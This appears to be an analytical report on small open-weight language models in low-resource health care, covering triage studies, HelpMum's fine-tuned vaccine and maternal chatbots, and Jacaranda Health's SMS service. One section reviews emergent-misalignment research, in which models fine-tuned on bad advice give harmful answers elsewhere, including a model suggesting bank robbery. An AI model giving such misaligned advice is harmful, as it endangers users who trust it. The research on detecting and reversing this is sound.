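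Marimuthu and colleagues also report that ChatGPT Health invented clinical details in 69% of its explanations and Gemma in 56%. These figures are probably too high, because the explanations were judged by another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which counted any clinical detail not in the patient's message as invented, even a reasonable inference. In one of the two published examples, a reply suggested postpartum depression to a new father with thoughts of suicide. The researchers call that diagnosis biologically impossible, but fathers can also have depression after a birth. In the other, more worrying example, Mistral referred to a raised result on a blood-clotting test that the patient had never mentioned. A care coordinator who trusted the explanation might have passed that result on to a nurse.

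### Consistent and wrong

A staff member who doubts a model's answer might rephrase the question and feel reassured if the answer stays the same. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) offers a way to check whether that reassurance is justified. The study ran five open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. Each model answered 600 medical questions, each worded in five ways: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, one with almost no instructions, and one that told the model to answer as a physician.

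Hariprasad scored consistency as the share of the five wordings that produced the most common answer. If a model answered A, B, B, B and A, its consistency was 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

On 200 questions from the American medical licensing exam, Google's Gemma 2 2B had the highest average consistency, at 0.89. It gave the same answer to all five wordings on 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong:

Right when all five answers agreed: 50 ÷ 127 = 39%

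Right on all questions: 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

Asking Gemma again therefore gave no information about whether its answer was right. Llama 3.2 3B was less consistent but more accurate, at 49%. At least one rewording changed its answer or made it unusable on 130 of the 200 questions, compared with 161 for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini.

A model can be consistent and wrong because rewording a question leaves most of its clues in place. If the model has learned a false link between a symptom and a disease, every wording that mentions the symptom will lead to the same mistake. A model that tends to pick a particular answer letter would also look consistent. Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 picked up its habits from the larger model it was trained to imitate, which is plausible but untested.

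Hariprasad also advises against telling a small model to act as a physician. On the licensing questions, Phi-3 Mini scored 26.5% with that instruction and 48% with the bare wording. But the effect was less general than Hariprasad's summary implies, because on one of the three question sets Llama 3.2 got its best score, 65%, with the physician instruction. The scoring method may also explain part of Phi-3 Mini's drop. The software kept only the first ten tokens of each reply and took the first standalone A, B, C or D as the answer, so it could have counted a reply beginning "A patient with" as an A.

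The Mass General Brigham prompt opened by telling the model it was an AI nurse. A clinic that wants to reuse the prompt with a small model should try it with and without that line.

### When the patient's tone changes

Patients' wording varies far more than five research templates do. *Sense and Sensitivity* compared ten physicians with GPT-4o and four open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, none of them small. For each case, the physicians and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did. Rewriting the descriptions in more emotional or colloquial language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

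Some of the rewritten descriptions may have changed the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the comparison on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Llama 3.3 70B lost 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. An organization's local model could therefore be as steady as the cloud model or much less steady, and the organization could not have known which from scores on the original text, where Qwen did well.

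Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. A large hospital can handle some extra appointments, but at a clinic with a waiting list, each one delays another patient.

### Seven tasks at a Swiss hospital

A clinic might want a model for more than triage. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested six open-weight models on seven tasks at Lausanne University Hospital, using stored French-language patient records. Three of the models had 8 to 10 billion parameters, three had 14 to 24 billion, and all ran on the hospital's own server. No clinician used the models in patient care.

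The server had three graphics cards, about ten years old, with 72 GB of memory in total. The cards could not handle the 16-bit format that some developers use to supply their models, so the software expanded each parameter to 32 bits. At that size, a model with 24 billion parameters takes up 96 GB, so part of it had to go into the server's slower main memory. A clinic with old or donated equipment could run into the same problem.

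In the table, F1 combines the share of real items a model finds with the share of its findings that are real. A perfect score is 100%.

| Task | Material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 99.8% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Find names, dates and other identifiers | 3,687 records | F1 of 34% (three models) |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 35% (Phi-4 14B) |
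| Translate from French to English | 20 discharge letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarize for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | Word-overlap score of 0.169 out of 1 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | No model made the text easier to read |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | Clinicians satisfied with no model |

The near-perfect score in the first row came from an easy task. The researchers inserted two sentences about a purple dinosaur named Jackson in half of the letters and asked what color the dinosaur was. Those sentences were easy to find because nothing else in a discharge letter resembles them. Finding a side effect among other symptoms and diagnoses is closer to real work, and the best score on that task was 35%.

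The failure to find identifiers matters to any organization that hopes to use a small model to remove names from its records before sharing them. Five of the six models scored zero on names. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meditron3, a family of models with extra medical training, returned "John Doe" every time. An older, much smaller kind of language model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own labelled documents scored 94%. Training on local records gave that model an advantage, but a clinic with one narrow, repetitive task may do better with such a tool than with a general chatbot.

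Medical training did not help much elsewhere either. Meditron3's version of Phi-4 invented material in 11 of 20 translations, compared with 2 of 20 for Phi-4 itself. It had also learned to stop after about 1,000 tokens, too short for many of the letters.

These results don't show how much quality the hospital gave up by using local models, because the researchers tested no cloud model on the same records. The low summary scores are weak evidence of poor summaries, since a good summary can use different words from the reference text. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer small models may do better. The poor ratings for treatment advice are stronger evidence, even with only ten cases, because three clinicians rated every answer and were satisfied with none of the six models.

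The Lausanne prompts also contained no worked examples, which can greatly improve a small model's performance. In *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) asked models to list the prescriptions, tests, scans and follow-ups that a doctor ordered during simulated consultations. MediPhi-Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter open-weight model from Microsoft, where the researchers work, matched the orders with an F1 of 42% when given only instructions and 66% with two examples in the prompt. GPT-4o reached a similar 68% with one example. Both models still left out or invented enough orders that a clinician would have to check every list.

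*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) compared replies to patients drafted by local and commercial models with replies written by experts. The best models cut the expected editing by only 25% to 26%, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal, and fixing some drafts could take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

### Tasks for a small model

The evidence supports using a small model to pull out information that a person can check against the source, such as a fact in a long record or the list of orders from a visit. Sorting messages by topic looks promising, but the local models that did it well had 27 billion parameters or more. Translation between French and English was acceptable with a clinician reading the result, but this is little evidence of how well the models would translate languages with less training data.

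The evidence does not support letting a small model decide that a message can wait, remove identifiers without further training, write instructions for patients, or recommend treatment. A small model could still be useful in triage if it only moved messages up the queue and staff read all the others as quickly as before. An emergency the model missed would then wait only slightly longer than it does now. However, the organization would not save any reading time, which is usually why it wants the model.

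None of the tests in this section was designed around safety-net patients. Of the 343 patients Moura Junior and colleagues describe, 79% were white, 5% Black and 3.5% Hispanic, and the paper gives no figures for income or insurance. All the messages came through a portal, so the study missed people who only phone or text. The Lausanne records came from a Swiss university hospital, and the other tests relied mainly on exam questions, written vignettes, Reddit posts and simulated visits. Waymark's Medicaid messages are still the closest match to the patients US community health organizations serve.

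## HelpMum's two fine-tuned models in Nigeria

HelpMum, a Nigerian social enterprise, runs WhatsApp chatbots that answer questions about pregnancy and childhood vaccination. Nigeria accounts for nearly 29% of the world's maternal deaths, and 2.2 million of its children have never had a vaccine, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025), an interview with the organization. HelpMum fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, separately for maternal health and for vaccination, using the same method and settings.

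Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), all HelpMum staff, had two doctors compare each fine-tuned model with the original. The doctors rated the maternal health model, MamaBot-Llama, slightly better than the original. They rated the vaccination model, Vax-Llama, slightly worse and raised five times as many safety concerns about its answers.

### How low-rank adaptation works

HelpMum used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix, W₀, unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, whose product serves as a correction:

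W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W₀, so the software can add the two. The number r is the rank. A low rank keeps A and B small but limits how complicated the correction can be. The constant α scales the correction.

At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original. The software then adjusts A and B to make the answer in each training example more probable. After training, it can add the correction to W₀ and save the result as a single matrix, so the new model runs as fast as the old one.

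HelpMum set r to 16 and α to 32, which doubles the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the saving is large:

Full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million numbers to train

LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers to train

HelpMum applied LoRA to seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which meant training about 42 million numbers, or 0.5% of the model. Training software stores extra data for every number it adjusts, so training fewer numbers saves memory. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

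LoRA makes fine-tuning affordable for a nonprofit, but it does not check the training data. It makes the model more likely to give the answers in the data, whether they are right or wrong, and training 0.5% of a model is enough to change its behaviour substantially.

### Where the training answers came from

Each training example was a question paired with an answer. The two data sets differed in both size and origin.

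| | Maternal health | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | Over 36,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Clinician-curated | About 32% | None |
| Written by GPT-4o from web pages | Share not reported | About 89% |
| From HelpMum's chatbot logs | Share not reported | About 11% |

A Nigerian doctor compiled the clinician-curated material, a guide to each of the 40 weeks of pregnancy. It made up 32% of the dataset, or about 11,500 pairs, more than the entire vaccination set.

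For the web material, HelpMum collected pages from the World Health Organization, UNICEF and Nigerian health sites, then used GPT-4o to turn them into questions and answers for Nigerian users. The sources were good, but GPT-4o could have misstated them or added details they didn't contain. Ajibade and colleagues describe no clinical review of these pairs. The answers in the chatbot logs also came from an AI system, so patients' questions may have been almost the only human-written text in the vaccination set.

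A clinician could have checked a random sample of the pairs before training. If 10 of 200 were wrong, the error rate in the whole set would probably be between 2% and 9%, or about 200 to 800 wrong answers in 9,000 pairs.

### What the doctors found

The test had 100 questions for each field, covering topics such as pregnancy complications, newborn care and vaccine schedules. The original model and the fine-tuned one answered every question. Two Nigerian doctors, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

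| Average score | Original, maternal | MamaBot-Llama | Original, vaccination | Vax-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 4.17 | 4.38 | 4.57 | 4.34 |
| Safety | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.98 |
| Fit with African settings | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Clarity | 4.04 | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.09 | 4.38 | 4.28 | 4.07 |
| Overall | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |

Overall, MamaBot-Llama scored 4.9% higher than the original model, and Vax-Llama scored 5.2% lower. Both differences are statistically significant, but each is only about a fifth of a point. An organization that saw only Vax-Llama's average of 4.03 out of 5 could easily have approved it.

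The doctors also flagged answers that contained specific problems, which Ajibade and colleagues call critical issues.

| Flags | Original, maternal | MamaBot-Llama | Original, vaccination | Vax-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Wrong for the setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

Critical issues halved for MamaBot-Llama but rose by 192% for Vax-Llama. Safety concerns about Vax-Llama's vaccination answers rose by 400%, from 1.5% to 7.5% of ratings. Two doctors rated 100 answers from each model, so 7.5% is 15 of 200 ratings. The number of unsafe answers could be smaller than 15, because both doctors may have flagged some of the same ones.

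The drop from 14 to 7 is weak evidence that fine-tuning made a difference, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The increase from 13 to 38 is stronger evidence, because a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Even if the doctors had flagged exactly the same answers, so that each problem was counted twice, chance would produce the increase only about 3% of the time.

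About two thirds of the safety concerns involved the cold chain, the refrigeration that keeps vaccines usable between the factory and the patient. One doctor noted that when Vax-Llama answered questions about power cuts, it didn't put enough emphasis on how soon a vaccine must be used after mixing. Mistakes like that could lead a health worker to give a child a spoiled dose.

The doctors preferred MamaBot-Llama in 78% of maternal health cases, but gave Vax-Llama and the original model almost identical preference scores (4.16 and 4.14). A pilot that only asked staff which model they preferred would have missed the rise in unsafe answers.

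### Staff as judges, AI as examiner

The two doctors both work for HelpMum, one as its medical director, and both are co-authors, although Ajibade and colleagues call them independent. Hiding the models' names reduces the risk of bias, but staff might still recognize the style of their own organization's material. Any bias would probably favour HelpMum's models, so it is a stronger reason to doubt MamaBot-Llama's improvement than Vax-Llama's decline.

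GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test questions, and no patients took part in the test. GPT-4o had also written much of the training data, so the questions may have been more like that data than like patients' messages, which are often short, misspelled or in more than one language. HelpMum had real questions in its chatbot logs and could have kept some of them for the test.

Ajibade and colleagues attribute the difference between the models mainly to data quality, and HelpMum gave allAfrica the same explanation. They may well be right, but the maternal health dataset was also four times as large. The original model was more accurate on vaccination (4.57) than on maternal health (4.17), so its vaccination score had less room to rise and more room to fall. HelpMum reports only one training run for each model, and a second run on the same data could have given somewhat different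 results.

It would be fairer to compare a model trained on 9,000 maternal health pairs that include clinician-curated content with one trained on 9,000 maternal health pairs without it. With LoRA, the extra training would take little compute, so the main requirement would be the doctors' time.

### Whether either model reached patients

HelpMum's chatbots, MamaBot AI and VaxAI, are in live use on WhatsApp and the messaging platform Turn.io, according to TechCabal's *HelpMum wins Grand Prize for AI for Social Impact*, a July 2026 press release. In August 2025, HelpMum handed VaxAI and five other vaccine tools to Nigeria's primary health care agency, according to TechCabal's *HelpMum transitions locally-built digital vaccine tools to Nigerian government*. Neither article names the model behind the chatbots.

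HelpMum's chatbots came before the fine-tuned models, whose training data came partly from the chatbots' logs, so the similar names don't establish that the models run the chatbots. HelpMum told allAfrica that it had fine-tuned AI models and put "this" on WhatsApp, but "this" could refer to these two models or to others. Ajibade and colleagues don't report that either model went live, or say where the models ran during the test. HelpMum's case therefore meets two of the four conditions, small and open-weight, but local deployment and live use are unconfirmed. By contrast, the conference paper *Demo* reports that UlizaMama, Jacaranda Health's Llama-based model in Kenya, answers mothers' questions every day.

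Other organizations can also download Vax-Llama. On the download page, HelpMum recommends it for chatbots in healthcare settings and says its training data includes "expert-verified information", but the study reports no expert-written content in the vaccination set.

The doctors may have rated a different version from the one on that page. HelpMum lists a loss there (how badly the model predicts the wording of held-back answers) of 0.36 on about 144 examples, while the study reports a loss of 0.74 and about 900 held-back pairs. The published file also appears to be a 4-bit version, judging by its size and number formats. A low loss doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that reproduces wrong answers will score well if the held-back answers contain the same mistakes.

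### Bad medical advice and unrelated questions

Vax-Llama got worse within its own subject. Fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one field can also make it give harmful answers in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, June 2025) studied this in small models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. According to a summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the study tested models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and found that one with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

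Later work found the effect in models small enough for a clinic to run on a laptop. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used LoRA to train the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on harmful medical advice. The trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts in 360 of 1,344 attempts (27%). A version trained on good medical advice gave none in 112 attempts, though on different prompts.

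HelpMum's starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, is also vulnerable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training it and other small models on bad advice about cars, careers or education made every model misaligned. For one of them, OLMo 3 7B, about 300 bad examples caused as much misalignment as the full set of 5,900. Those 300 examples were the model's entire fine-tuning set, so the result does not show that 300 errors among thousands of good answers would have the same effect.

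Wang and colleagues offer an explanation from their work on GPT-4o, which is not a small model. A language model learns how various kinds of characters speak, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Giving bad advice fits the malicious characters, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate them on other subjects too. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers found a feature inside the model associated with toxic characters, and could raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers by adjusting it.

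Other experiments found a weaker effect or none. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only the two largest instruction-following models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was not among them. Training on reckless medical advice lowered the alignment scores of all 12 models, especially the larger ones. But the scoring questions covered harm and human safety, so some of that drop may reflect only the recklessness the models had learned. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a general test.

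Mixing ordinary material into the training data seems to limit emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports negligible emergent misalignment in two models, with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, trained on half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat.

HelpMum's data does not closely resemble the data in these experiments. The researchers used deliberately wrong answers, while HelpMum asked GPT-4o for useful answers based on reputable health pages. Any errors in HelpMum's data were probably accidental and limited to a minority of answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health answers it was trained on were subtly wrong. If Vax-Llama's training data had contained that many wrong answers, the doctors would probably have flagged medical errors in more than 7 of 200 ratings. Vax-Llama's faults look like ordinary mistakes learned from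 thin or inaccurate material on vaccine storage.

HelpMum did not test either model outside its own field, so either could still show emergent misalignment. This matters because a mother who writes to a vaccine chatbot may also ask about an overdose, a violent husband or a child who has swallowed something.

If the problem did appear, a small amount of further training might reverse it. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 140 correct health answers. Afterward, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Such training would not fix specific errors such as Vax-Llama's cold chain advice, which need correct examples on the same subject.

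### Tests to repeat after every fine-tuning

Each of HelpMum's doctors read 400 answers. At two minutes per answer, that is about 13 hours each, too long for a small organization to repeat after every change to its model. A shorter, fixed set of tests can still catch the main problems:

1. Run the original and the new model on the same questions, hide which is which from the reader, and keep the original unless the new one is clearly better. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found that unmodified GPT-4o beat nearly every version they had fine-tuned on partly wrong data.

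2. Use real patient messages that were not in the training data, in every language patients write in. Good results in English say little about Hausa.

3. Count dangerous answers separately from the average score, and decide beforehand how many are too many. Finding none in 100 answers still leaves a possible true rate of about 3%.

4. Ask questions outside the model's field. Paulo and colleagues publish a list of 44, including ones about chest pressure, a swallowed button battery and a child who got adult ibuprofen. One answer to each would reveal an effect as large as Haseeb and Tahir's, though not a rare one.

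5. Send urgent messages through the whole service to check that they reach a person. A phrase list may miss some of a newly trained model's warnings, as it did with Qwen's in Waymark's test.

6. Test the exact file that will go into service, after any quantization. If it fails, try a version saved earlier in training, although Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early worked better for insecure code than for bad medical advice.

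## Jacaranda Health's message service for mothers in Kenya

Jacaranda Health uses a fine-tuned language model to answer patients every day through PROMPTS, its free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. According to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, PROMPTS had reached 3 million mothers in Kenya and received 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, with AI answering 70% of them. *Demo* reports over 12,000 questions a day in 2025, and MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, an undated competition entry probably from 2026, reports more than 15,000.

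UlizaMama, the model in live use, is based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3. The service has run on Amazon's cloud rather than locally. It is unclear whether UlizaMama is small, because Llama 3 first came out in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the abstract of *Demo* doesn't specify which one Jacaranda used.

### From enrolment to a reply

A woman typically enrols at her first antenatal visit, according to *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence* from IDRC, a Canadian development agency that helped fund PROMPTS. The service records her phone number, clinic, due date and choice of Swahili or English. She then receives roughly 10 to 40 texts a month during pregnancy and about 10 a month in the first year after the birth. She can text a question at any time from a basic phone.

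In *Technology in support of maternity*, Alramamneh describes how one mother, Leah Kyalo, used the service. When iron tablets made her vomit, she received a reply telling her to keep taking them. Another time, she found blood on her bedding, and the service directed her to the closest hospital.

Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) describes how the service handled messages at that time. Texts arrived through an SMS gateway, and a classifier predicted each one's topic and priority. A ticketing system then queued them for the helpdesk, most urgent first. Routine questions can get an automatic answer. If a message contains a danger sign, such as bleeding or reduced fetal movement, the system schedules a call from someone at the helpdesk.

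### Sorting questions into 176 topics

Jacaranda's 2023 model was a classifier, not a chatbot. The team started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model suited to labelling text. They hid 15% of the words in about 940,000 questions from mothers and trained the model to guess the hidden words. This adapted the model to the women's writing, which is often in Sheng, a mix of Swahili and English. Clinically trained staff had labelled 162,525 questions by topic, and the team used about 107,000 of these to train the model to sort messages.

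Sorting took up to two steps. One model chose among 58 topics, five of which were broad groups such as pain. If it chose a broad group, another model picked the specific topic, such as back pain or leg pain. The main model found 84% of the messages that belonged to each topic, on average, and the model for general pregnancy questions found 83%. If those averages held for a message that had to pass through both:

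84% × 83% = 70%

Many of the errors, such as confusing back pain with leg pain, would rarely do harm. Confusing tiredness with bleeding could be fatal, but the published scores count the two mistakes equally. Jacaranda Health does not report a separate miss rate for danger signs or break down the results by language. Unclear questions mostly ended up under general labels for pregnancy or babies, so a woman who described an emergency vaguely may have been more likely to get a routine reply.

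### From prepared replies to UlizaMama

The AI that Jacaranda introduced in 2019 sent replies that people had written in advance. A clinician can check each prepared reply once, and the main risk is that the software picks the wrong one. UlizaMama writes its own answers, so it can make a mistake that no clinician has seen.

Jacaranda Health's *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages* (2024) describes how the team built UlizaLlama, an openly available model that appears to be UlizaMama's predecessor. A 2023 version used Llama 2 and worked in Swahili. For the 2024 version, the team did the following:

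1. It trained copies of Llama 3 on text in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu, so that each copy learned to predict words in its own language or languages.

2. It merged the copies. Merging combines the parameters of models that share a starting point, for example by averaging them.

3. It fine-tuned the merged model to answer questions.

HelpMum skipped the language training and fine-tuned Llama directly on health questions. Jacaranda's extra work makes sense because Swahili is scarce in most training data. But merging can weaken what each copy learned, so the merged model needs to be tested separately in every language. Jacaranda reported promising medical accuracy and fluency but gave no scores in the announcement. According to AWS, the team also trained the model used in PROMPTS on more than a million health questions and answers.

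In the 2024 announcement, Jacaranda said staff would review and edit the model's responses before mothers received them. By 2025, AI was answering about 70% of questions on its own within minutes, according to Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, an article for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds Jacaranda. In the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI* (2025), Jacaranda's co-director says the team allowed more automation once it was confident the model did at least as well as a human, but doesn't say how the team compared them or what score was good enough.

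### Auditing thousands of answers a day

Answering 70% of 12,000 daily questions automatically produces 8,400 answers a day, far more than a small team can read. Jacaranda therefore uses an automated auditor. In its abstract, *Demo* describes the auditor only as a framework for "continuous quality assessment of model responses in production", without explaining how it grades answers, how often it is wrong or what happens after a bad grade.

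In a common design, the auditor is a second language model that reads the question and answer and scores the answer on a list of criteria, such as medical accuracy and whether it mentions danger signs. If the auditor runs before the service sends an answer, it can hold back a dangerous one, but it adds a short delay. If it runs afterwards, staff can use the scores to find repeated faults and correct the answering model, but the mother has already read the answer.

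Someone also has to check the auditor. As an example with invented rates, suppose that 1% of the 8,400 answers are unsafe, and that the auditor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags the answer | 67 | 416 | 483 |
| Auditor passes the answer | 17 | 7,900 | 7,917 |
| Total | 84 | 8,316 | 8,400 |

A nurse who read only the flagged answers would miss the 17 unsafe ones that passed. A random sample of 200 passed answers would include an unsafe one less than half the time, and a nurse would have to read about 1,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It would be more efficient to sample heavily from questions that mention headaches, bleeding, fever or the baby's movements, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

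An auditor may also make the same mistakes as the model. Rajasekharan gives the example of a pregnant woman in Kenya who writes "my baby is not playing". She means the baby has stopped moving in the womb, but a model without local training may treat the message as a question about a newborn's development. If the auditor misreads the message in the same way, it will give a high score to friendly advice about play.

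Rajasekharan mentions "audits and periodic reviews" as human checks but does not say how often they happen, how many answers nurses read, or whether the reviewers are independent of the team that built the model.

### A dozen people for 3,600 messages

The other 30% of questions go to about a dozen clinical nurses, according to Hamilton. Alramamneh counts 13 people on the helpdesk, including nutritionists and other health workers, and reports danger signs in 7% of messages. These figures imply a heavy load:

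Messages for the helpdesk: 12,000 × 30% = 3,600 a day, or 300 for each of 12 people

Messages that need a call: 12,000 × 7% = 840 a day, or 70 for each person

If each call took five minutes, 70 calls would fill nearly six hours of an eight-hour shift and leave about 34 seconds for each of the remaining 230 messages, even if all 12 people worked every day. The real load may be lower, because one woman may send several messages about the same problem, and Jacaranda may have hired more people since. But according to Alramamneh, one helpdesk worker deals with hundreds of messages a day, so the estimate is at least possible.

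Covering nights would leave even fewer people on duty at a time. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2021 and 2022 the helpdesk operated around the clock and answered high-priority messages within a minute. In 2025 Rajasekharan put the human response time for urgent messages at five minutes. If a dozen people shared three shifts, about four would be on duty at a time, and fewer with days off.

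Jacaranda does not appear to have published response times for nights or busy periods. An average would not be enough, because if 1% of the 840 urgent messages each day waited for hours, that would be about eight messages a day. An immediate automatic text telling the woman to go to the nearest hospital would reduce the danger of waiting for a call. PROMPTS already uses this wording in its scheduled messages about danger signs.

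According to The Global Health Network, Jacaranda also builds risk profiles from women's clinical details and past conversations so that the helpdesk can contact high-risk mothers first. This could help a woman who does not recognize a danger sign, but it also gives the small helpdesk staff more calls to make.

### Emergencies that nobody flags

Jacaranda's director of technology told Hamilton that the AI classifies the type and urgency of questions with 90% to 93% accuracy. As in Waymark's test, a program can have high accuracy and still miss emergencies. Because 7% of messages are urgent, a program that labeled every message routine would have 93% accuracy on urgency.

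Alramamneh reports a less favorable estimate from Jacaranda, that the program still makes errors in 30% of cases. The article doesn't define an error, and the figure may instead be the share of questions that go to humans, which is also 30%. According to the article, a human takes over if a mother is not satisfied with the answer. This works for answers that are obviously off topic, but it may miss false reassurance, because the mother may be satisfied with it.

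AI4D's *PROMPTS* says that 90% of high-risk cases now reach hospital care. On its website, Jacaranda Health describes a similar measure as the share of high-risk mothers "flagged by PROMPTS" who get care at a hospital. Suppose that 100 women have emergencies, the system flags 80, and 72 of those reach a hospital:

Share of flagged women who reach care: 72 ÷ 80 = 90%

Share of all women with emergencies who reach care through a flag: 72 ÷ 100 = 72%

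The published 90% would look the same if the system missed 20 emergencies or 50.

One of IDRC's success stories shows why the unflagged cases matter. Veronica Kavindu had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps in her last trimester. PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. Headaches and swelling late in pregnancy can be signs of pre-eclampsia, which can't be ruled out without measuring the woman's blood pressure. The advice IDRC reports doesn't include a blood pressure check.

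Kavindu may not have mentioned every symptom, and someone from the service did phone her, though the article doesn't say when. AWS reported a case in which the system flagged a message about severe headaches and blurred vision as urgent, and the woman went to a hospital right away. PROMPTS can therefore recognize a clear description of possible pre-eclampsia, but it is less clear how it handles milder or less typical descriptions.

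Jacaranda already asks mothers about their care each month through PROMPTS, so it could look for missed emergencies by also asking whether they had a serious complication. Nurses could then read what those women had texted in the days before the complication and count how many messages the system had treated as routine. This would miss women who died or stopped replying, so Jacaranda would also need hospital records. It does not appear to have published such a count.

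### What the trials tested

The best evidence that PROMPTS helps mothers comes from a randomized trial by Vatsa and colleagues, who include Jacaranda staff. They enrolled 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in late 2021. They invited women at half of the facilities to join PROMPTS. They later interviewed the women by phone.

| What women reported | Not invited | Invited |
|---|---|---|
| At least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% |
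| Recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | 48% |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% |
| Sought care for their own danger sign after birth | 14% | 16% |
| Sought care for a newborn's danger sign | 22% | 23% |

The increase in postnatal visits is the clearest benefit in the table. The increase in antenatal visits was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. PROMPTS had no significant effect on the researchers' combined measure of seeking care for danger signs. Women reported small gains in knowledge, birth preparation and newborn care, but the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths or other health outcomes.

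Jacaranda and its partners often quote much larger effects than the randomized trial found. AWS, AI4D and Hamilton all report a 20% improvement in antenatal visits. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the trial found a gain of 3.1 percentage points on a base of 78%, a relative increase of about 4%. In its 2023 paper, Jacaranda Health said its own tests found women on PROMPTS 3.51 times more likely to seek care for danger signs, a far larger effect than any the trial found.

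Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* compares the 88% of PROMPTS mothers who reported at least four antenatal visits with 57% of mothers nationally. But women usually join PROMPTS at an antenatal clinic, so they have already made at least one visit. In the trial, 78% of women not invited to PROMPTS also made at least four visits. Most of the gap may therefore have causes other than the messages. Mulago, which funds Jacaranda, says the evidence "lags behind" the rest of the program.

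A smaller study in two Nairobi informal settlements has a similar problem. Ochieng’, Hariharan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, compared women who had joined PROMPTS with women who had not. According to the abstract, members were 2.28 times more likely to complete four antenatal visits. In the paper's results, 2.28 is the odds ratio for attending any antenatal care, which 96% of members and 89% of non-members did. Four visits were completed by 76% of members and 69% of non-members, a difference that could be due to chance.

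Wealthier and more educated women were also more likely to join. Even if Jacaranda closely monitors the quality of its answers, it will learn nothing about poorer women who never enrolled, some of whom have no phone.

A randomized trial of an earlier version of PROMPTS, *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, gives some support to the claim that PROMPTS nearly doubles the use of family planning after birth. The trial lost too many participants to compare its different sets of messages.

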